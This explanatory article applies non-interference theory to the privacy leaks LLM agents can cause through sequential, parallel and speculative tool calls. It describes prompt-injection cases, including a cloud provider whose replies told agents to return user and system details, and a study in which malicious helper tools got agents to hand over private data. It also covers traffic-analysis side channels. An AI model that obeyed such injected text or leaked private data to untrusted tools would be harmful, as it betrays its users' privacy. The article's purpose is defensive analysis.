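# Can non-interference keep private data from untrusted tools when LLM agents act concurrently?

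## How an LLM agent's tool calls expose private data

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and reads their results. Many of these actions are calls to tools, such as a web search, a calendar, a map service, or a command line on the user's computer. Outside companies run many of these tools and receive information from every call to them. The text of a request may contain a private fact. The choice of service and the timing of the call may also reveal one, because the agent decides both after reading the user's private data.

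Non-interference, a computer security standard that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. This is demanding because it covers every visible effect of a secret, including copying the secret into a message. The standard is hard to meet when agents make several calls at once, because an outsider can then observe the order and overlap of the calls as well as their contents.

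### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

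Each new prompt in the agent's loop normally contains the whole previous prompt, so an email the agent read at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth, when the model writes a query to an untrusted service. Nothing in the loop itself keeps the email's contents out of that query.

A tool call consists of two separate events, a request and a reply. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* treats them as distinct items that share an identifier. Other events can happen between them, including another request. The model only writes the text of the request. The surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out, so the harness is a natural place to check outgoing data, for example with the label tracking that some recent agent runtimes perform.

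### Sequential, parallel and speculative calls

In the simplest arrangement, the agent makes calls sequentially, waiting for each reply before the model chooses the next step. Sequential calls are easy to reason about but slow.

Calls are parallel when a single response from the model contains several requests and the harness runs them together. Claude models may produce such batches by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Parallel tool use*, the developer can run the calls concurrently, one after another, or in some mixture, and then returns all the results to the model in one message. OpenAI's models can also request several functions in one turn unless the developer switches this off. The same output from the same model can therefore produce different patterns of traffic, depending on harness code that isn't in the model's input.

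Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, give an approximate formula for the time the loop takes:

$$L \approx \sum_{k} \Bigl( m_k + \max_{c \in C_k} t_c \Bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the total time, $C_k$ is the batch of calls in turn $k$, $m_k$ is the time the model needs in that turn, and $t_c$ is the time that call $c$ takes. The formula takes the maximum because a concurrent batch lasts as long as its slowest call. For sequential calls, it would take the sum instead. For example, a two-second search and a three-second map lookup take five seconds in sequence and three in parallel.

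Running tool calls in parallel saves little time in programming work. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of turns contain two or more calls. Across 212 recorded runs of Claude and Codex on long programming tasks, the average run spent 9,315 seconds inside tools, and parallel execution saved 54 of those seconds. A travel assistant may well save more, because it can look up flights, hotels and routes independently. But because the savings in programming are small, engineers have looked for another way to save time.

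The other way is through speculative calls, which the harness sends before the agent has decided that it needs their results. Speculation saves time because tool calls often involve remote services, and the agent would otherwise idle while it waits for them (*Speculate While You Reason*, 2026). The technique is practical because models are predictable. In the experiments of *SPORK* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B predicted the name of its own next tool before it had finished reasoning, with an accuracy of 74.6% to 99.6% across five benchmarks. Predicting the arguments as well is harder.

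*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speculative calls from parallel calls by the risk that the agent will abandon them. Parallel calls all belong to a plan the agent has committed to, whereas the agent may discard a speculative call even though the company that received it still has the record. This exposure arises only when speculation reaches outside services. TomasuLLM, built by Yu and colleagues, runs its guesses in isolated copies of the user's files and blocks network sends.

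### Prompt injection

In any of these arrangements, an agent can leak private data while doing what its user wanted, or because someone else has told it to. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request, web pages and emails all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. An attacker can therefore reach an assistant that reads email by sending it a message.

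Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but does not have the same remedy. Database programmers can build queries that keep commands and data apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that the usual defences for LLMs, such as detecting attacks or marking passages as data, try to impose this separation on a technology that has none. The agency prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In classical security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The agency expects prompt injection to remain a "residual risk" that no product fully removes, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

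Events in 2026 fit that expectation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. In December a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, was answering ordinary queries with instructions for the agent that had made them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the user's login name and public IP address, the name of the model, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer return such material as prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. But the text came from an established supplier in reply to a routine request, so a user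 could hardly have avoided it by staying away from disreputable websites.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that an agent should not combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to give the agent instructions to send the private data out. Almost any outbound request can carry the data, even one that loads an image. This kind of theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing. Software companies have usually responded to reported attacks by closing the outbound route, but Willison points out that they cannot do this for users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

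The rule is aimed at theft, but accidental disclosure requires fewer conditions. An agent with private data and an outbound connection can leak a secret without any attacker's text in its prompt, because its plans depend on what it has read. Even a perfect filter for malicious instructions would not remove that dependence.

### Tools that harvest data from other tools

A tool can obtain private data without access to its source if the agent gives it the data. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Les Dissonances*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference, using LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents. In both frameworks, tools cannot directly read each other's results, but the agent passes results along whenever the next step seems to need them. The agent also picks tools largely by their developers' descriptions, so a malicious developer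 can advertise a tool as a helper for a popular one, for example as a check on its input. The agent then tends to call the helper just before or just after the popular tool and give it data from the task.

The researchers built a system that generated such a helper for each of 66 real tools, then ran test agents on suitable tasks. The agents used the helper for 50 of the tools (about 75%). For 48, they gave the helper data it should not have received, and for 45, the helper could corrupt the real tool's inputs or outputs. The data the helpers could access included names, physical addresses, document contents and medical search queries.

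A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds, so these totals show how many tools an attacker could exploit but give little indication of how often an attempt works. The median success rate for harvesting, which is more informative, was 100% for LangChain tools when the helper ran before the genuine tool and 30% when it ran after. For LlamaIndex tools, the medians were 80% and 60%. The agents used GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues collected the tools between October 2024 and March 2025, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for models in late 2026. However, the attacks exploited the influence of tool descriptions on the model, and OpenAI still instructs developers to use a tool's description to explain when and how the model should call it.

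### A mailbox, a search service and a map service

A small example helps distinguish the routes by which a secret can escape. An assistant reads its user's private mailbox and plans a trip. The mailbox holds one secret bit, $s$, which is 1 if the user has an appointment at a clinic and 0 otherwise. To plan the trip, the assistant calls two untrusted tools, search and maps. A tool is untrusted if its operator may record, combine and exploit everything the tool receives, and may choose its replies. The operator may be a criminal or a company that wants to learn about its customers.

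Security theory calls secret data and actions high, and those visible to the observer low. The mailbox and $s$ are high; the requests that arrive at search and maps, and the replies that leave them, are low. The observer is whoever tries to learn the secret, and a useful definition states exactly which events, orders and times this party can see. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. If the assistant works sequentially, the low part of the trace is

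search request, search reply, maps request, maps reply.

If the two calls overlap, it may instead be

search request, maps request, search reply, maps reply.

Such a run could reveal $s$ in five ways. Each row of the table changes one feature of the assistant's behaviour and keeps the others fixed as far as possible.

| Route | When $s = 0$ | When $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The assistant searches for hotels near the station | The assistant searches for hotels near the clinic |
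| Order | It calls search, then maps | It calls maps, then search, with the same wording |
| Overlap | It sends the maps request before the search reply arrives | It waits for the search reply before it sends the maps request |
| Delay | The maps request follows the search reply at once | The maps request follows two seconds later |
| Extra call | It sends maps one request | It sends maps the same request twice |

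All of this can happen without a fault or an attack. An assistant that knows of an appointment might reasonably check the travel time before looking for a hotel, or pause to read the clinic's email again. The argument reveals the secret through message content. The other four routes are side channels, which reveal a secret through something else, such as the order, timing or existence of a call. An operator can also trigger any of the five deliberately by planting instructions in a reply.

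How much of this an observer sees depends on which servers' traffic they can access. A single provider sees the traffic at its own servers, which according to Mohammadi and colleagues typically includes the arguments, the account, the arrival time and the size of each request. From its own logs, the search company knows what the assistant asked and when, but not which service the assistant called first, because it receives one request either way. If the search and map companies share their logs, they can merge the two records by time and recover the order and overlap of the calls, as far as their clocks agree. A company that runs both services can do the same.

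A network observer, such as an internet provider or whoever runs an office's wireless network, cannot read the arguments of an encrypted tool call, including the word "clinic". The observer can still see the timing, size, direction and frequency of packets, which *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identifies as the basis of traffic analysis. The destination is usually visible too, and the observer can watch the connections to both services at once.

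The pattern of an agent's network traffic can reveal what the agent is doing. *ANT* (2026) presents a dataset of traffic from working agents and tests 13 existing analysis methods. These methods could infer aspects of an agent's behaviour but often missed malicious tasks that resembled harmless ones. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined encrypted traffic between groups of cooperating agents and the models they used, not between agents and their tools. An observer with access to every feature of the traffic could identify the group's task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The observer was still right 54% to 59% of the time after the researchers removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, leaving features such as timing, pauses and direction.

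## Goguen and Meseguer's definition of non-interference

Whether the travel assistant leaks the clinic appointment depends on what the search and map companies would have seen if the mailbox had held something else. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) bases its definition of security on this kind of comparison. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

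The definition does not specify how a system achieves this. An engineer could encrypt the data, put the two groups on separate computers or rewrite the program, and the same test would apply.

### The state machine and the purge function

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a state machine. It has a set of users $U$, a set of states $S$, a set of commands $C$, a set of outputs $Out$, a starting state $s_0$, and two functions:

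$$do: S \times U \times C \to S \qquad\qquad out: S \times U \to Out$$

The value $do(s,u,c)$ is the state that follows when user $u$ issues command $c$ in state $s$, and $out(s,u)$ is everything $u$ sees in state $s$. A "user" may be a person or a program. Because $do$ and $out$ are functions, the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same commands from the same starting state always produce the same outputs.

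A history $w$ is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a user and a command. Write $[\![w]\!]_u$ for what $u$ sees after the machine has run through $w$ from $s_0$. The purge function $P_G$ takes a history and deletes every command that a member of group $G$ issued, leaving the rest in order. Group $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$, written $G :\mid G'$, if

$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![P_G(w)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

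The left side is what $u$ sees in fact, and the right side is what $u$ would have seen if $G$ had done nothing.

The purge can also be limited to certain commands. Suppose a file F did not exist at the start, and the purge removes every command that creates, changes or deletes it. If those commands do not interfere with $u$, F must always appear to $u$ not to exist, whatever other people have done with it.

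### A disk that passes and a disk that fails

A disk has two blocks and two users, High and Low. Each user has one command, *save*, which takes a free block if one is available to that user and otherwise does nothing. The state $(h,l)$ records how many blocks High and Low occupy, and Low sees only $l$. The disk is either partitioned, with one block reserved for each user, or shared, so that either user can take both.

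Let $w$ be the history in which High saves twice and then Low saves once. Purging High's commands leaves a single save by Low.

| Disk | States during $w$ | Low sees after $w$ | States during purged $w$ | Low sees after purged $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | (0,0), (0,1) | 1 |
| Shared | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,0) | 0 | (0,0), (0,1) | 1 |

The shared disk violates non-interference because High can signal a 1 to Low by filling it and a 0 by leaving it empty, even though Low never reads anything High wrote.

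A machine fails the definition if the equation fails for any history, so finding one history where it holds doesn't show that the machine passes. For example, if High saves only once before Low does, Low sees 1 on both sides of the equation even on the shared disk. Showing that the partitioned disk passes requires an argument that covers every possible history, because there are infinitely many.

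### Policies and access control

A security policy, in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, is a set of non-interference statements. A policy of isolation says that a group neither interferes with outsiders nor suffers interference from them. A military policy might say that users with secret clearance must not interfere with users who have none. For the travel assistant, the policy could be

$$\{\text{mail}\} :\mid \{\text{search}\} \qquad\qquad \{\text{mail}\} :\mid \{\text{maps}\}$$

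where *mail* stands for whatever puts messages in the mailbox. Nothing here stops the user's own request from influencing a search, which is just as well, because the search would otherwise be useless. The 1982 paper also allows conditional statements, for policies with permitted exceptions.

Goguen and Meseguer separate the security policy from the model of the system. They propose that designers first find out what a community needs, then write it as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. If the community needs to hide the order of calls but the requirement omits this, a system proven to meet the requirement may still reveal the order.

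Access control, the older approach, regulates which users may read or write which objects. In the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, users may not read files classified above their clearance or write to files classified below it. These rules are easy to check, but they don't cover influences that the model doesn't describe as reading or writing. Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, gives the example of a user with low clearance who tries to create a file with the same name as an existing secret one. The system's refusal reveals that the secret file exists.

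Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, showed that access control guarantees non-interference if "observe" and "alter" have exact meanings and cover everything in the state that commands depend on. The shared disk's monitor leaves out the number of free blocks. If it treated that number as an object, it would have to forbid High and Low from sharing the disk this way, because High's saves alter the number and the outcome of Low's saves depends on it.

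However, non-interference allows some actions that Bell–LaPadula forbids. For example, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, it lets a low user copy one secret file onto another, provided that the user learns nothing by doing so.

Access control is a poor fit for the travel assistant's problem. The assistant is allowed to read the mailbox and to call the search service. The leak comes from doing one after the other, and a system that checks each action separately will approve both.

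### Unwinding

In a second paper, *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984), Goguen and Meseguer gave a practical way to prove non-interference. Their method, unwinding, replaces the claim about all histories with checks on single steps. (Inference control is the separate problem of stopping people from deducing secrets by combining facts they are allowed to know.)

The proof begins with a relation between states. Write $s \sim_u t$ if $s$ and $t$ are meant to look alike to user $u$, and let $a$ stand for an action, meaning a user together with a command. Rushby requires $\sim_u$ to be an equivalence relation, so that, among other things, two states that both look like a third also look like each other. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, state the conditions for machines whose outputs depend on the state, as they do here:

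| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | If $s \sim_u t$, then $out(s,u) = out(t,u)$ | States that look alike give $u$ the same output |
| Step consistency | If $s \sim_u t$, then $do(s,a) \sim_u do(t,a)$ | The same action keeps them looking alike |
| Local respect | If the user of $a$ must not interfere with $u$, then $s \sim_u do(s,a)$ | A forbidden influence changes nothing that matters to $u$ |

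These conditions suffice because, if one copy of the machine runs $w$ and another runs the purged $w$, their states look alike to $u$ throughout. Both copies start in the same state. When the purge keeps an action, both copies perform it, and step consistency ensures that their states still look alike to $u$. When the purge deletes an action, only the first copy performs it, and local respect ensures that its state still looks like the second's to $u$. By output consistency, $u$ therefore sees the same thing in both copies after the last action.

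On the partitioned disk, two states look alike to Low if they have the same $l$. Low's output is $l$, so output consistency holds. High's save never changes $l$, so local respect holds. Step consistency holds because Low's save sets $l$ to 1 whatever $h$ is, and High's save leaves $l$ unchanged. The disk has four states and two actions, so these few checks prove non-interference for every history.

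The same relation fails step consistency on the shared disk. States (0,0) and (2,0) look alike, but after Low saves they become (0,1) and (2,0), which don't look alike. If states must also have the same number of free blocks to look alike, step consistency holds, but local respect fails because High's save changes that number. The theorem implies that no relation can meet all three conditions on an insecure machine like this one. Rushby also proved the converse, that every secure machine has a relation that meets them.

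Finding the relation is usually the hard part, and Nelson and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to write and to audit. But the method scales to real software. The developers of NiStar, an operating system kernel, used a variant of the three conditions to prove non-interference for code in C and assembly.

### Deleting commands or varying data

The purge removes only high users' commands, so the definition doesn't protect private data that is in memory from the start. Suppose the assistant's memory already holds the mailbox when the machine starts, and no high user issues any commands. Purging then removes nothing, so the two sides of the equation are always equal, and the assistant passes even if it sends the whole mailbox to the search company.

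According to the Purdue notes, this result assumes that the starting state in the 1982 model contains no sensitive information and that secrets enter only through commands. The definition therefore requires hiding what high users do, but not data already in the starting state.

In 2004 von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, gave the missing half a name, nonleakage. It keeps the commands fixed and varies the starting data. With only two levels, high and low, and with $run(s,w)$ for the state that $w$ produces from $s$, the condition is

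$$s \sim_L t \;\Rightarrow\; out(run(s,w),L) = out(run(t,w),L) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

If two starting states differ only in their secrets, Low must see the same thing whichever of them is real.

Nelson and colleagues advise choosing between non-interference and nonleakage by what the system must hide. Non-interference suits a system that must conceal whether a process has done something, such as allocating memory, while nonleakage suits one that may reveal the allocation but must protect the contents of the memory. A private mailbox mostly calls for nonleakage, because the secret is what the messages say. The mail is there before the assistant starts, and the search company may already know that the assistant can read it.

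When an email arrives while the assistant is working, its arrival may also be secret. Von Oheimb's noninfluence property combines both requirements. The 1982 definition can also handle this case if we treat the mailbox as initially empty and have a high command deliver each message. Purging the high commands then leaves the mailbox empty. Because the machine is deterministic, this also covers comparisons between different secrets. If the observer sees the same thing with a clinic appointment in the mailbox as with an empty mailbox, and the same is true for a court appointment, the observer can't tell the two appointments apart.

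Von Oheimb applied nonleakage to the Infineon SLE66, a smart card processor. An earlier security model of the chip counted a secret as leaked only if its exact representation appeared on the external interface, so it missed partial or indirect leaks. A filter that searches an agent's outgoing messages for the word "clinic" misses such leaks too.

### Why a single trace cannot show a violation

Suppose the search company's log contains the query "hotels near the clinic". The assistant may have leaked information from the mailbox, or the user may have typed those words and the assistant would have sent the same query whatever was in the mailbox. Telling which happened requires knowing what the assistant would have done with the same request and a different mailbox, and the log doesn't record that.

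Most requirements on programs are easier to check than non-interference. "The assistant never sends a payment without confirmation" is a trace property, meaning that each run satisfies or violates it independently of the others. Non-interference is a property of the whole set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their general name. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. The distinction affects which tools engineers can use. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) notes that the standard logics for specifying programs refer to one run at a time, and proposes logics that refer to several together.

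A tester can refute non-interference with two runs that agree on everything except the secret and differ in what the observer sees. Removing behaviour from a secure system can make it insecure. In Ryan's simplest example, a high event $h$ may precede a low event $l$. The system is secure only if $l$ can also happen without $h$. If an engineer removes the runs in which $l$ happens without $h$, anyone who sees $l$ can deduce that $h$ happened.

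The same thing can happen when a harness blocks suspicious calls. Suppose the assistant normally makes a search, and the harness cancels it whenever the mailbox mentions a clinic. No private text leaves the computer, but the missing search reveals the appointment. A monitor that watches only one run therefore cannot test for non-interference. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that can be checked within one run, such as blocking all outside calls once the agent has read anything private.

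### The dual property for integrity

Turning the definition around gives a property for integrity, the protection of trusted data and actions from untrusted influence. Kenneth Biba had done the same for access control by inverting the Bell–LaPadula rules, so that, as Ryan puts it, a low-integrity subject cannot alter an object of higher integrity. For non-interference, $G$ becomes the untrusted users and $G'$ those who rely on the results:

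$$\{\text{search}, \text{maps}\} :\mid \{\text{bank}\}$$

Here, the replies from the search and map companies must not affect the payment instructions that the bank receives from the assistant. A prompt injection that changes a payment violates this requirement.

Confidentiality and integrity are independent. An assistant might send the search company a fixed query, which reveals nothing, and then obey an instruction in the reply to pay a stranger. Another might ignore all instructions in replies but put the clinic's address in its query. *SPA* (2026) describes agent systems that therefore keep a label with one part for confidentiality and one for integrity. These systems combine the labels of everything the model has been exposed to, then block any tool call that violates a confidentiality or integrity policy.

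Full integrity is too strict a requirement for a travel assistant, because searching would be pointless if the replies could not influence anything it told the user. The requirement makes sense for selected outputs, such as the recipient of a payment.

### The mailbox assistant as a state machine

We can apply the definition to a sequential, deterministic version of the travel assistant. Its state consists of the secret bit $s$ and a log of the requests it has sent. At first $s = 0$ and the log is empty. The mail server's high command *clinic* delivers the appointment email and sets $s$ to 1. The user's command *plan* makes the assistant carry out its whole plan, one call after another. For simplicity, the tools give fixed replies.

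For the history $w$ = *clinic*, *plan*, the purge deletes the email *clinic* and leaves *plan*. The table compares the logs of three versions of the assistant.

| Assistant | Log after $w$ | Log after purged $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks through the argument | Search: hotels near the clinic; maps: station to centre | Search: hotels near the station; maps: station to centre |
| Leaks through the order | Maps: station to centre; search: hotels near the station | Search: hotels near the station; maps: station to centre |
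| Does not leak | Search: hotels near the station; maps: station to centre | Search: hotels near the station; maps: station to centre |

Whether an assistant passes depends on how the designer defines $out$. Suppose each company sees only its own requests. Then the first assistant fails because the search company receives a different query, while the second passes because each company receives the same single request in both cases.

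If the companies merge their logs, the designer has to add an observer whose output is the whole log in order, and the second assistant then fails too. Listing the two companies as members of the same group isn't enough, because the formula checks each member's output separately and neither output shows the order of the calls. An assistant that sends a duplicate maps request when $s = 1$ fails under either definition, because the map company receives two requests instead of one.

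The choice of commands matters too. If each request were a separate low command, the formula would also compare the logs after the first request. In the version that leaks through order, the search company's log would then be empty in one case and contain a query in the other. The assistant would fail the definition even though the company can't see the maps traffic, because the comparison in effect lets the company count the assistant's steps.

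We can confirm by unwinding that the third assistant is safe even from an observer who sees the merged log. We say that two states look alike if they have the same log. Delivering the email does not change the log, and *plan* always adds the same two entries, so all three conditions hold for every history. The assistant can still use the appointment by requesting hotels for the whole town, sorting them on the user's computer by distance from the clinic, and showing the result only to the user.

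### What an LLM agent does differently

The proof for the third assistant relies on assumptions that don't hold for a real agent. The first is that the agent is deterministic. An LLM normally chooses its words partly at random, so two runs with the same mailbox can produce different calls. This means $[\![w]\!]_u$ no longer stands for a single output, and a difference between two runs may not come from the secret. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents, models an agent's runs as a probability distribution and uses a probabilistic form of non-interference. Non-deterministic versions of the original definition also exist.

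Treating the random choices as part of the starting state makes the machine deterministic again, but a harmless system can then fail non-interference. The Purdue notes describe a cipher that combines a secret message with a stream of random bits and shows Low the result. With the random bits held fixed, any change to the message changes what Low sees, so the cipher fails non-interference. But Low doesn't know the random bits and learns nothing from the result if they are truly random. Ryan makes a similar point about encryption in general, that non-interference detects causal influence, which need not carry usable information.

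The definition also requires a fixed account of what each observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer assume that $out$ contains everything the system gives a user, and do not describe what users may learn in other ways. An agent's observers can change after the analysis. The user may install another tool, or two companies may begin to share their logs. A proof for the old $out$ does not cover the new one. *PACE* specifies a finite set of places where data can leave, including the agent's final answer to the user.

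The model has no clock, so an assistant that pauses for two seconds between its calls when $s = 1$ produces the same log as one that never pauses, and it satisfies the definition. Ryan describes the assumption that adversaries cannot observe timing as wholly unrealistic but a reasonable place to start. Adding the times of requests to the output would expose the pause, but the analyst would then need a model of how long each step takes.

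Finally, $do$ accepts one command at a time. If the assistant sends the search and maps requests together, the analyst must either order them or treat the pair as a single command, and neither choice describes two calls in progress at once. The difficulty also arises outside agents. Nelson and colleagues surveyed formally verified kernels, file systems and other software with proofs of this kind, and every system they analysed was single-threaded.

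## Checking non-interference by comparing behaviours

When an agent makes random choices, the 1982 definition no longer has a single output on each side to compare. The natural fix is to compare everything the assistant might do when the clinic email is present with everything it might do when the email is absent. Researchers have made that comparison in many ways. Ryan and Schneider's *Process Algebra and Non-interference* describes how the original notion had difficulty handling non-determinism, where several outcomes are possible, and how this led to a growing number of rival definitions.

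### Non-deducibility

Sutherland was the first to define security for non-deterministic systems, according to *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (2016). A system satisfies non-deducibility if nothing the low observer can see rules out any sequence of high inputs. Let $v$ be a low view, meaning everything the observer sees and does in a run, and let $K(v)$ be the set of high input sequences that could have accompanied it. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, state the requirement for systems in which High and Low each act once per tick of a shared clock:

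$$K(v) = A_H^{|v|} \quad \text{for every possible low view } v.$$

Here $A_H$ is the set of high actions and $|v|$ is the number of steps in the view. The observer learns from the clock how many actions High has taken, but must learn nothing about which actions they were.

Suppose the travel assistant picks at random whether to search for hotels near the station or near the park. It satisfies non-deducibility if both queries remain possible whatever the mailbox holds, but fails if the clinic email rules out the park, because a query about the park then reveals that there is no appointment. Non-deducibility also accepts the cipher that the deterministic definition wrongly rejected, since every secret message is compatible with every encrypted one. However, it considers only what is possible, so an assistant still passes if it almost always chooses the park when there is no clinic email and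 almost never when there is one. Probabilistic definitions address this gap.

### Transition systems and four checks

Later definitions compare systems step by step, using a labelled transition system. This consists of sets of states, actions and transitions, where $p \xrightarrow{a} q$ means that action $a$ can take the system from state $p$ to state $q$. The model represents non-determinism by allowing several transitions with the same label to leave one state. The action $\tau$ stands for an internal step that no outsider sees.

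In a notation for such systems, the process $a.P$ performs $a$ and then behaves like $P$. The process $P+Q$ behaves like either $P$ or $Q$, and the process $0$ has stopped. The process $P \mid Q$ runs $P$ and $Q$ side by side and lets them communicate.

*Classification of Security Properties* (Focardi and Gorrieri, 2001) uses this notation to compare many definitions of security. Most of its checks start from two altered copies of a system $P$, one where high actions cannot happen ($P \setminus H$) and one where they can happen but each appears as $\tau$ ($P/H$). If a low observer can tell the copies apart, high activity has a visible effect.

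The result depends on which differences between behaviours count. Trace equivalence requires only that two systems can produce the same sequences of visible actions. Weak bisimilarity, written $\approx$, requires them to match each other at every step. If one system takes a visible action, the other must be able to take the same action, with any number of $\tau$ steps before and after it. If one takes a $\tau$ step, the other can match it with any number of $\tau$ steps, including none. In both cases, the resulting states must match in the same way.

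| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SNNI (strong non-deterministic non-interference) | $P \setminus H$ and $P/H$ have the same traces |
| BSNNI (its bisimulation form) | $P \setminus H \approx P/H$ |
| BNDC (bisimulation-based non-deducibility on composition) | $P \setminus H \approx (P \mid Q) \setminus H$ for every high process $Q$ |
| SBNDC (strong BNDC) | $P' \setminus H \approx P'' \setminus H$ whenever $P$ can reach $P'$ and a high action takes $P'$ to $P''$ |

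Non-deducibility on composition requires that connecting the system to a high partner $Q$ never makes a difference that a low observer could notice. With traces, the partners are unnecessary because Focardi and Gorrieri proved that the trace form of this property is identical to SNNI. The partners do matter with bisimilarity, but SBNDC avoids trying every one by comparing the system just before and just after each high action. SBNDC implies BNDC, which implies BSNNI, which implies SNNI.

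### Five versions of the travel assistant

In the following versions of the assistant, *read* (opening the clinic email) and *fetch* (receiving its attachment from the mail server) are high actions. The *search* and *maps* requests are low, and the observer sees both companies' logs in order.

| Assistant | Process | SNNI | BSNNI | BNDC | SBNDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $\text{search}.0 + \text{read}.\text{search}.0$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
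| Reordering | $\text{search}.\text{maps}.0 + \text{read}.\text{maps}.\text{search}.0$ | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cancelling | $\text{search}.0 + \text{read}.0$ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Waiting | $\text{search}.0 + \text{read}.\text{fetch}.\text{search}.0$ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Economising | $\tau.\text{search}.0 + \text{search}.\text{search}.0 + \text{read}.\text{search}.0$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

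The steady assistant sends the same request whether or not it reads the email. The reordering assistant calls maps first only if it has read the email, so even comparing traces reveals the difference.

The cancelling assistant drops its search after reading the email. Its traces are the same whether *read* is hidden or prevented, since the observer sees either nothing or one search in both cases. But when *read* is hidden, the assistant can move silently to a state where it can no longer search. It cannot do this when *read* is prevented, so the two versions are not bisimilar.

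The waiting assistant has the same form as an example in *Noninterference Analysis of Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and colleagues, 2023). BSNNI accepts it because, with high actions hidden, nothing stops the attachment from arriving. BNDC rejects it because a mail server might let the assistant open the email and then withhold the attachment. The assistant would get stuck, and the missing search would reveal that it had opened the email. Focardi and Gorrieri found the same fault in a program that controlled access to secret and public files. A high user could ask to read a file and never collect the answer, which blocked the program for everyone. They fixed it by adding buffers to hold the answers and turning each write request into a single step.

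The economising assistant, another of Focardi and Gorrieri's examples, sends one search after reading the email. Without the email, it may send two searches or decide, in a step the observer can't see, to send only one. An observer who sees a single search therefore can't tell whether the assistant read the email, so the assistant satisfies BNDC. It fails SBNDC because two searches are possible just before it reads the email and only one just afterwards. SBNDC is therefore stricter than necessary if the only concern is what this observer can deduce.

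### What trace equivalence misses

Each search that arrives from the cancelling assistant proves that the assistant has not read the email. Focardi and Gorrieri showed that an attacker can exploit this kind of leak, even though someone still waiting for a search can never be sure that it won't arrive later. They took three copies of an access-control program that a high user could block, and combined them with some otherwise secure components. After some initial noise, the combined system carried one bit at a time from High to Low without error.

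They also considered testing equivalence, which can detect blocked systems too, but rejected it because it handles endless internal activity badly. An insecure version of the program passed the test based on this equivalence when they added a backup routine that no user could see.

Electronic passports are a real example. Each contains a chip that a reader queries by radio, and the standard set by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, requires that outsiders cannot link two uses of the same passport. Horne and Mauw (2021), in *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities Using Bisimilarity*, express this requirement by comparing the real system, where a passport can take part in many sessions, with an ideal one, where each passport works only once and so has no repeated uses to link. Passports are unlinkable if an attacker cannot tell the two systems apart.

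For a decade researchers disagreed about whether the original protocol, Basic Access Control, met this requirement. A 2010 analysis based on bisimilarity concluded that it did, but the proof was accepted because of a bug in the checking software. A 2016 analysis proved that no attack existed under trace equivalence. In 2019 Horne and Mauw's team showed that bisimilarity fails and used this failure to construct an attack.

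The attacker keeps open a session with a reader that a traveller has just used, then relays messages between this reader and a nearby passport. The reader's messages depend on the keys of the traveller's passport, so the nearby passport continues the protocol if it is that passport and returns an error if it isn't.

Trace equivalence misses this because an analyst can see the complete record of messages before choosing which passport in the ideal system took part in which session, and so can find a run that produces the same record. Bisimilarity requires a match at each step, before the attacker has chosen the next message.

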